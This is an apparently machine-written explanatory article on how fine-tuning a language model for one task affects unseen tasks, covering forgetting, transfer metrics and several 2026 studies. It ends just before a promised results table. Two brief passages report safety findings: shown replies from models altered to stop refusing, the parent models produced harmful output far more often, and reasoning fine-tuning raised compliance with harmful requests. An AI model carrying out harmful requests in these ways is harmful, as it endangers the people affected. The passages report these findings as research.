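# Fine-tuning for one task and performance on unseen tasks: what is lost, and what meta-learning and continual learning recover

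## What is task-specialised fine-tuning, and how is success on unseen tasks measured?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already learned from a large, general body of data. Developers use it to fit a general model to a particular task, such as solving mathematics problems or estimating the nutrients in a meal, with far less data than training a new model would need. Performance on that task usually improves, but performance on other tasks may fall, and after long or repeated fine-tuning the model may also learn new tasks more slowly. Two related branches of machine learning are meta-learning, which aims to make a model quick to learn a new task, and continual learning, which aims to let a model learn many tasks in a row without losing the earlier ones. Whether either helps a specialised model with tasks it never trained on depends heavily on what counts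 as such a task and which quantity a study measures.

### Pretraining, full fine-tuning and LoRA

A large language model starts with pretraining. From books, websites and other text it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training lowers the average of −log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over all positions t, which shrinks whenever the model puts more probability on the token that really came next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes afterwards and uses different data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, write these data as N pairs of an instruction xᵢ and a desired answer yᵢ, and the quantity to minimise as

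L = −(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The sum runs over the supplied pairs and nothing else. An update that makes the supplied answers likelier and also ruins the model's French lowers this loss all the same. The model as it stood before fine-tuning is the parent model.

The word "fine-tuning" covers several procedures. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, note that it may refer to updating every parameter, to training with some layers frozen, or to training small added modules. Full fine-tuning updates everything, so each specialised copy is as large as the parent. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, a hundred such copies take about 35 terabytes, as Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, calculated.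 Their alternative, low-rank adaptation, trains a small addition instead. A layer of the network multiplies its input vector u by a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W, places two thin matrices A and B beside it, and computes

Wu + BAu

W has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where the rank r is a small number such as 4. A reduces u to r numbers, and B maps those to an output of d numbers. A constant also scales BAu. B starts at zero, so before the first training step the layer behaves exactly as it did in the parent.

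An attention matrix W in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or 150,994,944 weights. With r = 4, LoRA's matrices A and B have 49,152 weights each, or 98,304 together, which is one for every 1,536 in W. A hundred LoRA versions of GPT-3 need about 354 gigabytes of storage because they all share one frozen copy of the original model.

A LoRA module is an example of task-specific parameters, which serve only one task or dataset. Although W is frozen, the model's behaviour changes while the module is switched on, because BAu is added to the output for every input, including inputs unrelated to the trained task. Since W itself has not changed, subtracting BA restores the parent model exactly. A system with several modules needs a rule for choosing which to switch on, and the right choice is far from obvious for a task that none of them was trained on.

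### What "unseen" can mean

The terms *task*, *dataset* and *domain* overlap in everyday use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) formally separates task from domain. A domain is a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution over them. A task is a set of possible labels together with the function that assigns a label to each input. A dataset is a finite collection of labelled examples. For example, deciding whether a review is favourable is one task. Film reviews and restaurant reviews are two domains for that task, and collections of film reviews from two websites are two datasets, which differ in length, vocabulary and labelling.

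"Unseen" can mean at least four things. A test may use new examples from the dataset used for training, which is ordinary held-out testing. It may use new classes, as when a classifier trained on some bird species has to tell others apart. It may use a new dataset for a familiar task. Some benchmarks are designed to allow this, such as Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets. Or the test may use a new kind of task, such as summarising after training only on classification. Strictly, an unseen task is one from which fine-tuning used no examples, whether or not its dataset or domain is also new.

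A study's result can depend on how strictly it defines "unseen". *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) introduced FLAN, a language model fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions, and used a stricter definition than some earlier work. Earlier studies had sometimes excluded only the test dataset from training, so a model could train on several entailment datasets (which test whether one sentence follows from another) and then be tested on another entailment dataset as an "unseen" task. FLAN's designers grouped datasets into clusters by type of task and trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving that whole cluster out of training. They also removed paraphrase datasets when testing entailment, and entailment datasets when testing paraphrase. Many claims about generalisation are based on less demanding tests. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation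 research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language, the most common kind of study, making up more than 30% of the total, tests transfer to a new domain.

### Two learning goals and an extra way to overfit

Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples or training steps. Each training task has a support set of labelled examples for adapting the model and a query set for scoring the adapted model. An inner loop adapts the model to the support set, and an outer loop changes the starting weights or the adaptation procedure to improve the query score.

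Continual learning trains a model on tasks one after another, usually without access to the old data. The goal is a model that can still do the earlier tasks and can learn new ones. A sharp loss of earlier abilities during this training is called catastrophic forgetting.

Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, compares the goals of meta-learning and continual learning. A meta-learner has all its training tasks available at once and is scored only on new tasks, so forgetting doesn't affect its score. A continual learner gets its tasks in sequence and is scored on every task so far. (Multi-task learning, which trains on many tasks together, is traditionally tested on those same tasks.) A good result in one field is therefore weak evidence of success in the other. Adel also distinguishes tests that give the model each input's task from tests that don't, which matters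 for any model with reserved parameters. Suppose a model learns to tell the digit 1 from 2, and later 7 from 8. If it is given the task, it never has to tell a 1 from a 7. Otherwise it must, although no training task included both digits.

A model trained on many tasks can overfit to the tasks themselves as well as to their training examples. It may then do well on new examples of its training tasks and still fail on a new task. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that must estimate how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. Each object is a task, and the support set shows that object's standard position. With few training objects, the network can memorise every standard position and recognise the object from the query picture. It then scores well on new pictures of those objects without using the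 support set, but it fails on an unfamiliar object because it has never learned to get the standard position from the support set. Yin and colleagues call memorisation complete when the prediction carries no information from the support set once the query input and the weights are fixed.

*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) measured the effect on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 image classes, using MAML, which learns starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few gradient steps. Each task offered one example of each of five classes, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. When the researchers kept the classes in fixed groups of five with fixed labels, accuracy on new tasks was 30%. When they kept the same groups but shuffled which class had which label, accuracy rose to 43%, because memorised labels no longer helped and the model had to use the support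 set. Mixing the groups as well raised it to 46%. On Omniglot, a simpler set of handwritten characters, models reached 98% even with fixed labels, provided training stopped early. The paper also describes a subtler failure, in which the model uses the support sets of its training tasks, but in a way that does not carry over to new tasks.

### Four measurements that papers often merge

The most familiar measure is the score on held-out examples of the trained task. Retention is how much of the parent model's ability on other tasks remains after fine-tuning. The two can move in opposite directions. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models fine-tuned for mathematics with their parents. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 11.3% to 56.0%, while the score on IFEval, a test of following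 formatting instructions, fell from 71.3% to 52.7%.

Retention can be measured as the score that remains after fine-tuning or as the amount lost, and the two measures can rank models differently. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports both, using five language-understanding benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Models that learned the new tasks better also tended to score higher on those benchmarks afterwards, but some of them had lost more from their own starting scores.

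The zero-shot score on unseen tasks is a model's score on tasks it was not trained on, with no worked examples. A benchmark outside the fine-tuning data can measure both retention and transfer. A score below the parent model's means the model has lost ability, and a score above it means transfer. Retention and transfer are still separate questions, because a model can keep all of the parent's abilities without improving on new tasks.

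Speed of learning a new task needs further training, and so a different experiment. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, compares two learning curves, one for the model that has already learned earlier tasks and one for a reference model that learns the new task alone. If AUC is the average success rate over training, between 0 and 1, then

transfer = (AUC − AUC_reference) / (1 − AUC_reference)

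A reference of 0.6 and a result of 0.7 give 0.25, because the gain of 0.1 is a quarter of the possible 0.4. A model may learn a new task quickly for reasons unrelated to earlier tasks, so *NeuMoSync* (2026) compares it with the same network reset to random weights before each task and counts only the difference as transfer. For fine-tuned language models, *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) divides the area under the base model's loss curve on a new task by the same area for the model under test. A value below 1 means that the fine-tuned model learned more slowly, a sign of loss of plasticity, which is a decline in the ability to learn anything new. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports this loss in models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, which did worse on a held-out Vietnamese task after long multilingual training.

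The choice between these measurements has led to at least one dispute. Several studies had found that reducing forgetting did little to help models learn new tasks. *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (Chen, 2023) attributes this result to the measure used, because the restrictions that protect old tasks also lowered scores on new ones. When the test measured only how easily a new task could be learned from the model's internal representations, models that forgot less did better on image classification.

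Reporting only the gain from fine-tuning can mislead when models start from different scores. *Streaming Tax* (2026) compares vision-language models converted for live video with their offline parents, after fine-tuning both on the same 1,000 to 5,000 examples of two new tasks. On average, the converted models gained 2.8 percentage points more than their parents, but they had started 2.8 points lower and finished only 0.1 points ahead.

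### The accuracy matrix

Most of these quantities fit into one table, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed for models that learn T tasks in sequence. After training on each task i, test the model on every task j, including tasks still to come, and write the accuracy in row i, column j as R(i, j). Let b(j) be a reference accuracy on task j before any training in the sequence. Then:

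- Average accuracy: ACC = (1/T) Σ R(T, j), over j = 1 to T.
- Backward transfer: BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], over j = 1 to T − 1.
- Forward transfer: FWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], over j = 2 to T.

Backward transfer is the final score on an earlier task minus the score just after learning it, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is the score on a task just before training on it, minus a reference score b. The invented run below has three tasks, with scores in per cent and the parent's scores as b.

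| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 46 | 42 |
| After training on task 2 | 80 | 85 | 34 |
| After training on task 3 | 70 | 81 | 88 |

Average accuracy, taken from the bottom row, is (70 + 81 + 88) / 3 = 79.7. Backward transfer is [(70 − 90) + (81 − 85)] / 2 = −12. Forward transfer is [(46 − 50) + (34 − 40)] / 2 = −5, so the model started each new task an average of 5 points below the untouched parent.

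The three summary formulas omit some results. Task 1 ends 20 points below its peak but 10 above the parent, and backward transfer measures only the fall. The 42 in the last column, a small gain on task 3 after training on task 1, enters none of the formulas. The formulas also don't capture learning speed unless one tests more often and adds rows, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest. A model can have good backward transfer and still perform poorly. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment with rotated handwritten digits, twenty small networks, one per task, forgot nothing (BWT of 0.00) but reached an average accuracy of only 0.56 after one pass through the data. Their method, which checks each update against stored examples of old tasks, reached 0.86.

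Forward transfer needs the most care because papers define b differently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used the accuracy of a randomly initialised network. That accuracy is close to guessing, so for a pretrained model, forward transfer counts everything learned in pretraining as a gain from the sequence. If tasks 2 and 3 above are four-way multiple choice, guessing gives 25%, and forward transfer for the same run becomes [(46 − 25) + (34 − 25)] / 2 = +15. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) uses the parent's score, which suits fine-tuning much better.

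Some papers use the name "forward transfer" for other measures. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), on models that control robots, takes the score after training on each task and subtracts the score of a model trained on that task alone. If such single-task models reached 87 and 86 on tasks 2 and 3, the invented run would score [(85 − 87) + (88 − 86)] / 2 = 0. This measures whether earlier training hampers later learning, but it does not measure performance on tasks the model has not been trained on. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) uses the name for plain zero-shot accuracy, which it compares with that of the untrained backbone. Adel's survey describes its reference in one place as a randomly initialised model and in another as a model that has learned the task on its own.

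*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports two versions of forward transfer, one measured against the base model's zero-shot score and one against a single-task model. On the same runs, elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, scores −0.06 by one version and 1.97 by the other. A forward-transfer figure is therefore close to meaningless unless its reference is stated.

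### How many tasks, and compared with what?

A claim about unseen tasks generalises from the tasks in the test to others like them, so the sample size is the number of held-out tasks. More questions per task sharpen the estimate for each task and do little for the claim. Suppose a model's true accuracy varies between tasks with standard deviation σ_B, individual answers vary within a task with standard deviation σ_W, and the test has T tasks with n questions each. The variance of the average score is then

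(σ_B² + σ_W²/n) / T

Suppose the standard deviation between tasks, σ_B, is 10 points and the standard deviation between questions within a task, σ_W, is 50 points, which is about right for right-or-wrong questions that the model answers correctly half the time. Five tasks with 1,000 questions each then give a standard error of 4.5 points. Raising the number of questions per task to 100,000 leaves it at 4.5, whereas going from five tasks to ten lowers it to 3.2. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) uses learning theory to separate error within tasks from error across tasks in the same way, assuming that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution. Benchmark designers seldom choose tasks that way, and ten near-identical entailment datasets provide much less information than ten independent tasks.

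Few-shot image classification studies can easily overcount their independent samples. Researchers usually generate hundreds of small tasks from a single dataset and report a confidence interval of ±1.96σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy across tasks and T is the number of tasks. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oops, I Sampled it Again* that these tasks reuse the same images. With 600 tasks of 100 images each from a texture dataset of 840 test images, each image appears about 70 times on average. For one classifier, the usual interval was ±0.52 percentage points. Sampling without reuse allowed at most eight tasks and gave an interval of ±4.50. The narrower interval describes how much the result would vary if tasks were drawn again from the same images. Neither interval covers performance on a new dataset, because all the tasks come from one dataset.

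As a simple partial remedy, Lafargue and colleagues recommend testing both methods on the same tasks and analysing the differences in their scores. These differences vary less than the raw scores because hard tasks tend to be hard for every method. On a traffic-sign dataset, the usual confidence intervals seemed to show that one method was better than another, but the paired comparison reversed that conclusion.

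The natural baseline for a fine-tuned model is its parent, the model it was trained from. A score of 70% on an unseen task is no evidence that fine-tuning helped if the parent already scores 75%. The parent can also use a few examples in its prompt without any training, so a method that adapts to a new task from a few examples has to beat the parent given the same examples. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. They found that the prompted models could generalise more flexibly, though fine-tuning still worked well in some of the cases they tested.

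The prompt also needs testing, however. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), with one worked example, every base model except Qwen3-0.6B beat its instruction-tuned version on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. But worked examples raised the base Qwen3-8B's score from 52% to 72% and lowered the base SmolLM-3B's from 62% to 45%, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. A study that used the same prompt format for both parent models would therefore underestimate one of them.

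## How much does fine-tuning on one task cost a model on others?

Fine-tuning on one task can lower a model's scores by more than 70 percentage points on some tests and raise them on others. Two studies from 2026 cover most of that range. In one, fine-tuned models were usually much worse than their parent models at general tasks. In the other, scores outside the training subject fell at first but ended above the parent's. The studies started from different kinds of parent model and measured different things, which probably explains much of their disagreement.

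### Losses in models with instruction-tuned parents

The mathematics models that gained on AIME and lost on IFEval come from a larger comparison by Tang and colleagues of 19 pairs of parent and fine-tuned models on 11 benchmarks. Sixteen of the fine-tuned models are popular downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, eight specialising in mathematics and eight in coding. Tang and colleagues trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal from a description. All 19 parents were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow users' requests. Fine-tuning improved the target task every time, but it lowered the general scores by 33.2 points on average.

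The table gives some of the averages. The last column is for a remedy in which the parent model answers after reading the fine-tuned model's reply.

| Fine-tuned for | Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | Parent with fine-tuned reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024, % correct | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics | IFEval, % of prompts followed | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench (programming problems), % solved | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
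| Coding | CoQA (questions within a conversation), % correct | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 |
| Coding | ACPBench (planning), % correct | 77.0 | 65.9 | 78.8 |
| Nutrition | Average error on English meals (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Nutrition | Replies in the user's language, % | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |
| Nutrition | Recognises that the input is not food, % | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |

The 33.2-point loss is a plain average over 11 general scores. Two of them come from the three nutrition models and fell by about 75 points each. Without those two, the average loss is 23.7 points. Seven of the 11 scores measure the form or wording of a reply, such as whether a program has exactly three comment lines, or whether the solution to a translated maths problem uses the right language's word for "answer". Those seven fell by 40.2 points on average. The other four, from three reading-comprehension tests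 and a planning test, measure whether the answer is right, and they fell by 20.8 points on average. The losses were therefore largest for format and language, but not limited to them. In one 14-billion-parameter coding model, the score on CoQA, a reading-comprehension test, fell by 73.4 points.

The nutrition models show how narrow training data can cause this. In both training and testing, their prompt included instructions to reply in the language of the meal description and to report zeros for input unrelated to food. But all 40,000 training descriptions were in English and about meals, so neither instruction ever affected the correct answer. After training, the models almost never followed the first instruction and followed the second less than a quarter of the time.

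### What a 94.2% recovery rate means

Tang and colleagues propose a remedy, SFT-as-context, that needs no further training. The fine-tuned model answers the query first. The parent model then receives the query, that answer and fixed instructions to keep the answer unless it finds a concrete error or a broken requirement. In one example, the task was to find the remainder of a polynomial division and write entirely in lowercase. The parent alone used lowercase but made an arithmetic error, while the fine-tuned model found the right remainder but used capital letters. Given the fine-tuned model's answer, the parent kept the mathematics and changed the capitals to lowercase.

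To measure the result, the researchers define a recovery rate. For tests where a higher score is better, it is

R = [s(combined) − min(s(parent), s(SFT))] / |s(parent) − s(SFT)| × 100%

The recovery rate is the share of the gap between the two models that the combined system closes, so 0% matches the worse model and 100% matches the better one. On IFEval with the mathematics models, the combined system regained 17.1 of the 18.6 lost points, or about 92%. The average over the 11 general scores is 94.2%, raised slightly by ACPBench, where the combined system beat both models and the rate was 116.2%. The combined system scored within 2.2 points of the parent on average, and it kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning.

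A second pass alone doesn't produce these results. When the parent revised its own nutrition estimates, its average error on English meals stayed at 36.6. The fine-tuned model used the right language 1.3% of the time when it revised its own replies. Choosing between the two models isn't enough either, because some queries need both sets of abilities. MathIF attaches formatting rules to mathematics problems, and a reply succeeds only if both the answer and the format are correct. The parents succeeded 21.1% of the time and the specialised models 15.1%. Always picking the better of the two replies would reach 27.2%, and SFT-as-context reached 30.7%.

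The method requires storing and running two models, although for mathematics and coding the parent's reply added at most 13% to the number of generated tokens. It also depends on a competent parent. Parents with 7 billion parameters often broke the formatting rules by returning only a final answer, which left an average gap of 7.5 points on MathIF's formatting score, compared with 1.8 for 32-billion-parameter parents. The parent can rely too heavily on the first reply. In a separate test, the first replies came from models altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The parents gave harmful replies 17.4% of the time alone and 62.3% of the time when shown those first replies. The method trains neither model, so the fine-tuned weights don't change. It combines what the two models can already do, which is enough to solve some queries that neither solves alone, as on MathIF.

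### Scores that fall and then recover

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned base models that had not been instruction-tuned. Their main run trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger model wrote the solutions, each with a long passage of reasoning before the answer, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the right answer. Training took 640 updates over eight epochs (passes through the data).

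The training data contained no science or programming tasks, yet both improved. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3%. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%. A test partway through training, though, could have given the opposite impression. These are averages over three repeat runs, in per cent except for the last column:

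| Updates | MATH-500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parent) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 320 | 94.9 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

(The parent's GPQA score is 41.8 here and 44.1 in the main comparison. The test has only 198 questions, so a difference of two points means little.)

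The last column suggests that during the dip, after 20 updates, the model had learned to write at great length but not to reason well at that length. On one geometry problem, a model saved after 40 updates kept returning to the same dead end until it reached the token limit. The model saved after 640 updates made an arithmetic mistake on that problem, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it. Ren and colleagues also reproduced the weak transfer reported in earlier studies just by stopping training after one epoch.

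### What the recovery depends on

Eight epochs give the model both more updates and more repetition than one. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 640 and compared training on about 2,500 problems eight times with training on 20,480 problems once. Both runs processed the same total number of examples. The run with repetition scored higher, with 59.9% against 46.8% on GPQA and 61.7% against 48.0% on AIME 2024. The default run, which trained on all 20,480 problems eight times, scored 63.3% and 66.0%. Ren and colleagues credit the further gain to more varied data, but the default run also used batches eight times as large and so processed eight times as many examples. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the further gain came from variety.

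The quality of the solutions mattered even more. Training instead on NuminaMath's human-written solutions to the same problems, which are usually short and sometimes skip steps, made Qwen3-14B-Base worse on almost every benchmark. LiveCodeBench fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, IFEval from 64.2% to 52.8%, and MATH-500 from 77.8% to 74.8%. Training on the original data without its reasoning passages avoided this harm and raised IFEval to 71.7%, but AIME 2024 rose only from 14.7% to 17.0%. Training on long reasoning about Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, raised AIME 2024 to 41.7% and GPQA to 53.0%, although IFEval fell slightly to 61.3%. The game teaches almost no mathematical knowledge, so the model probably learned general habits of trying things, checking them and backing out of mistakes.

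Weaker models benefited less. With the same data and schedule, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, showed marginal gains or losses on every test. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 8.8 points on GPQA but only 1.9 on LiveCodeBench. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that started with weaker reasoning, rose from 20.9% to 41.4% on GPQA but fell from 51.1% to 46.9% on IFEval. Training on Countdown raised Qwen3-14B's AIME score by 27 points but InternLM's by less than one.

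The researchers then tried to make the model overfit. Training for sixteen epochs with a gradually falling learning rate kept scores stable or improved them. The same number of epochs at a constant rate lowered some scores outside mathematics late in training. Doubling that constant rate lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics, and replies began to get longer again. Several tests still showed the early dip under a constant rate, so the falling rate in the default schedule doesn't cause it. For this kind of data, stopping too early seems to be a more common mistake than training too long. However, training on long reasoning made all three main models much more likely to carry out harmful requests.

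### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The parent models are the most important difference. An instruction-tuned model has already learned to answer in the user's language, keep to a format and stop when it has finished. Tang and colleagues' parents scored as high as 98.8% on tests of such habits, and a model that starts there can hardly improve and has a lot to lose. A base model has far less of this to lose and plenty of room to gain from learning to reason at length. Ren and colleagues chose base models because they wanted to separate new abilities from the retention of old ones.

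The tests differ in the same way. Most of Tang and colleagues' general scores measure whether the model still does what its parent did, while Ren and colleagues put more weight on hard reasoning problems that the parent often got wrong. Even LiveCodeBench has different roles, as the target task for Tang's coding models and an unseen task for Ren's mathematics models. The two studies share IFEval, and there they partly agree. Ren's Qwen3-14B improved on it, but InternLM lost 4.2 points, and Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2% to 42.3% while its GPQA score rose from 31.6% to 50.2%. (The scores aren't directly comparable between the studies. Tang and colleagues count a prompt as a success only if the reply follows every instruction in it, and Ren and colleagues count instructions one by one.)

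Data and training length explain less of the difference than one might expect. Tang's mathematics and coding models, like Ren's, trained mostly on long reasoning, so that can't explain why their results differ. The nutrition models trained on short answers to one narrow kind of query. They received 1,570 updates, more than twice as many as Ren's main run, and had the worst losses on other tasks. Longer training can restore abilities that the training data exercises, such as careful reasoning, but there is no reason to expect training on English meal descriptions to restore French. The nutrition models' learning rate was a fifth of Ren's, and the rate affects forgetting too. Neither study trained a base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same data with the same schedule, so each factor's contribution is still a guess.

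### Classification tasks and generation tasks

*Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the kind of target task also matters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on two generation tasks (summarising articles and writing questions) and three classification tasks (judging sentiment, detecting paraphrases, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another), using 2,000 to 6,000 examples per run. They compared the results with those of the parent model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

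On new datasets for the same task, the classifiers matched the parent model on sentiment and beat it on the other two tasks. The generation models did worse than the parent. For example, a model fine-tuned to summarise news was worse at summarising scientific papers. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because a classifier chooses from the same short list of answers in a new domain, whereas good summaries there may look quite different from those in training.

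The pattern reversed across tasks. Models fine-tuned to summarise or write questions generally kept their ability to classify, but models fine-tuned to classify scored close to zero on summarising and question writing because they mostly printed class labels. After the prompts were reworded so that different tasks no longer began the same way, the model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews started to summarise again, although it still couldn't write questions.

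Generation models fine-tuned with worked examples in their training inputs did better on new datasets than ordinary fine-tuned models, and sometimes better than the parent model. Their weights also moved less from the parent's. For classifiers, the same change lowered accuracy on the trained task. These results all come from one small model at a learning rate of 0.002, forty times the rate Ren and colleagues used. The contrast between generation and classification may well hold more generally, but the size of the losses is a poor guide to current models.

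### Can anyone predict the loss in advance?

In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning helps similar tasks and hurts dissimilar ones. They trained a separate LoRA module for Llama 3.2 3B, another base model, on each of nine datasets and tested every module on ten. Leaving out each module's own task, 49 of the 80 results were better than the base model's and 31 were worse. This is a much milder result than Tang's, but again the base model had little performance to lose. It scored 33.3% on a three-way classification task and 51.5% on a two-way one, which is about chance level.

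Similarity between tasks was a poor predictor of how training on one affected another. Training on code raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 9.4 points, but training on mathematics lowered the coding score by about one point. Training on Goat, a dataset of short arithmetic answers, raised GSM8K accuracy by only 3.6 points, even though both are mathematics. Krishna and colleagues think length matters here, because the code solutions are closer in length to GSM8K's solutions than Goat's answers are. They also measured how similar the datasets are in style and meaning, but neither measure reliably predicted the gains on GSM8K.

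The mix of labels in the training data also had large effects. About 81% of the shopping reviews in Flipkart are positive. A module trained on them scored 77.2% on IMDB film reviews, while one trained on a version of Flipkart with many more negative reviews scored 57.8%. Skewed labels in a test set can also exaggerate transfer. On Flipkart, the parent scored 63.6%, and modules trained on other datasets scored from 5.9% to 85.6%. Always answering "positive" would score about 81%, so a high score there is weak evidence that a module understands sentiment.

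A more promising method looks inside the parent before any fine-tuning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The method has two steps:

1. Put worked examples from the planned training data into the parent's prompt, and find the 100 features whose activity changes most. When the researchers later fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, 57 of the 100 predicted features were among the 100 that really changed most.
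2. Take questions from another subject and measure how much those 100 features change when worked examples from that subject go into the prompt. A large change predicts a large effect of fine-tuning on that subject.

The score for a subject is the average over its questions of Σ (hⱼ with examples − hⱼ without examples)², where hⱼ is the activity of feature j and the sum runs over the 100 features.

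Zhang and colleagues tested the score by fine-tuning three instruction-tuned models on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They measured the change in each subject category of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Performance fell in nearly every subject, but by very different amounts. Engineering fell 12.0 points in Llama 3, 9.8 in Qwen2.5 and 9.3 in Gemma 2, while history changed by no more than one point in any model. Even performance on the mathematics questions fell slightly in two of the three models. The correlation between the score and the size of the change was above 0.75 for all three. It was 0.77 for Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on code and 0.71 for Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on health dialogues.

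Those correlations probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers calculated the ones for LIMO only on the subjects that changed most and least. The score also predicts how much performance on a subject will change, but not whether it will improve or worsen. That hardly matters for instruction-tuned parents, where almost every change was a loss, but it would matter a great deal for base models like Ren's, which can gain. For reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of supplied answers, the correlation was low, mainly because the method's first step picked the wrong features.

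Even a rough ranking can help someone decide what to add to the training data. Zhang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law questions to LIMO, using the parent model's answers as targets. Increasing the share of engineering questions clearly improved the engineering score, but increasing the share of law questions made almost no difference to the law score. Law was the subject that had lost least in Qwen2.5.

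## Why does a fine-tuned model lose abilities it was not trained to change?

The fine-tuning loss counts only the supplied examples, so a model can get worse at other tasks without raising the loss. That doesn't explain why it can get worse within a few hundred steps. Researchers have proposed three main causes. The model may learn the answer format of its one task and then use it everywhere, training may distort the internal features that other inputs depend on, or the ability may survive in the weights while ordinary prompts no longer trigger it. All three probably occur, in different kinds of model and at different points in training.

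### Learning the answer format first

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), Wang, Si and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter base model, on RTE, a small entailment dataset whose answers are all "True" or "False". After 300 steps, 90% of the model's replies to trivia questions were also "True" or "False", even though each prompt included a worked example with a proper answer. After 500 steps, more than 99% of its replies to requests for a German translation were "True" or "False" too. Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation, where "format" covers the language, length, punctuation and capitalisation of the answers as well as any fixed list of labels.

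Every example in a single-task dataset has the same format, so every example pushes the weights towards that format. To see when learning the format dominates training, the researchers shuffled RTE's labels at random. A model trained on the shuffled data can still learn to answer "True" or "False", but learns nothing about entailment. They then compared the gradients from the real and shuffled datasets, which are the directions in which each would change the weights. At step 0 the cosine similarity was close to 1, so the two datasets changed the model in almost the same way, which means the earliest training teaches mostly format. After 400 steps the similarity was about 0.2.

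Their remedy, ProMoT, stores the format in a part that can be taken off again:

1. Freeze the model and train a soft prompt, which is a set of 100 vectors placed in front of the input. Training adjusts these vectors directly, so they need not correspond to any words.
2. Freeze the soft prompt and train the model with the prompt still attached. The prompt already produces the right format, so the model has less reason to learn it.
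3. Remove the prompt for any task with a different format.

ProMoT did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the trained tasks. It scored 92.8% on RTE, compared with 92.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. On English–French translation it scored 41.3, compared with 41.8, on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The table shows results on eight other tasks, with four worked examples in the prompt. Each score runs from 0 to 100, but the measures differ between tasks.

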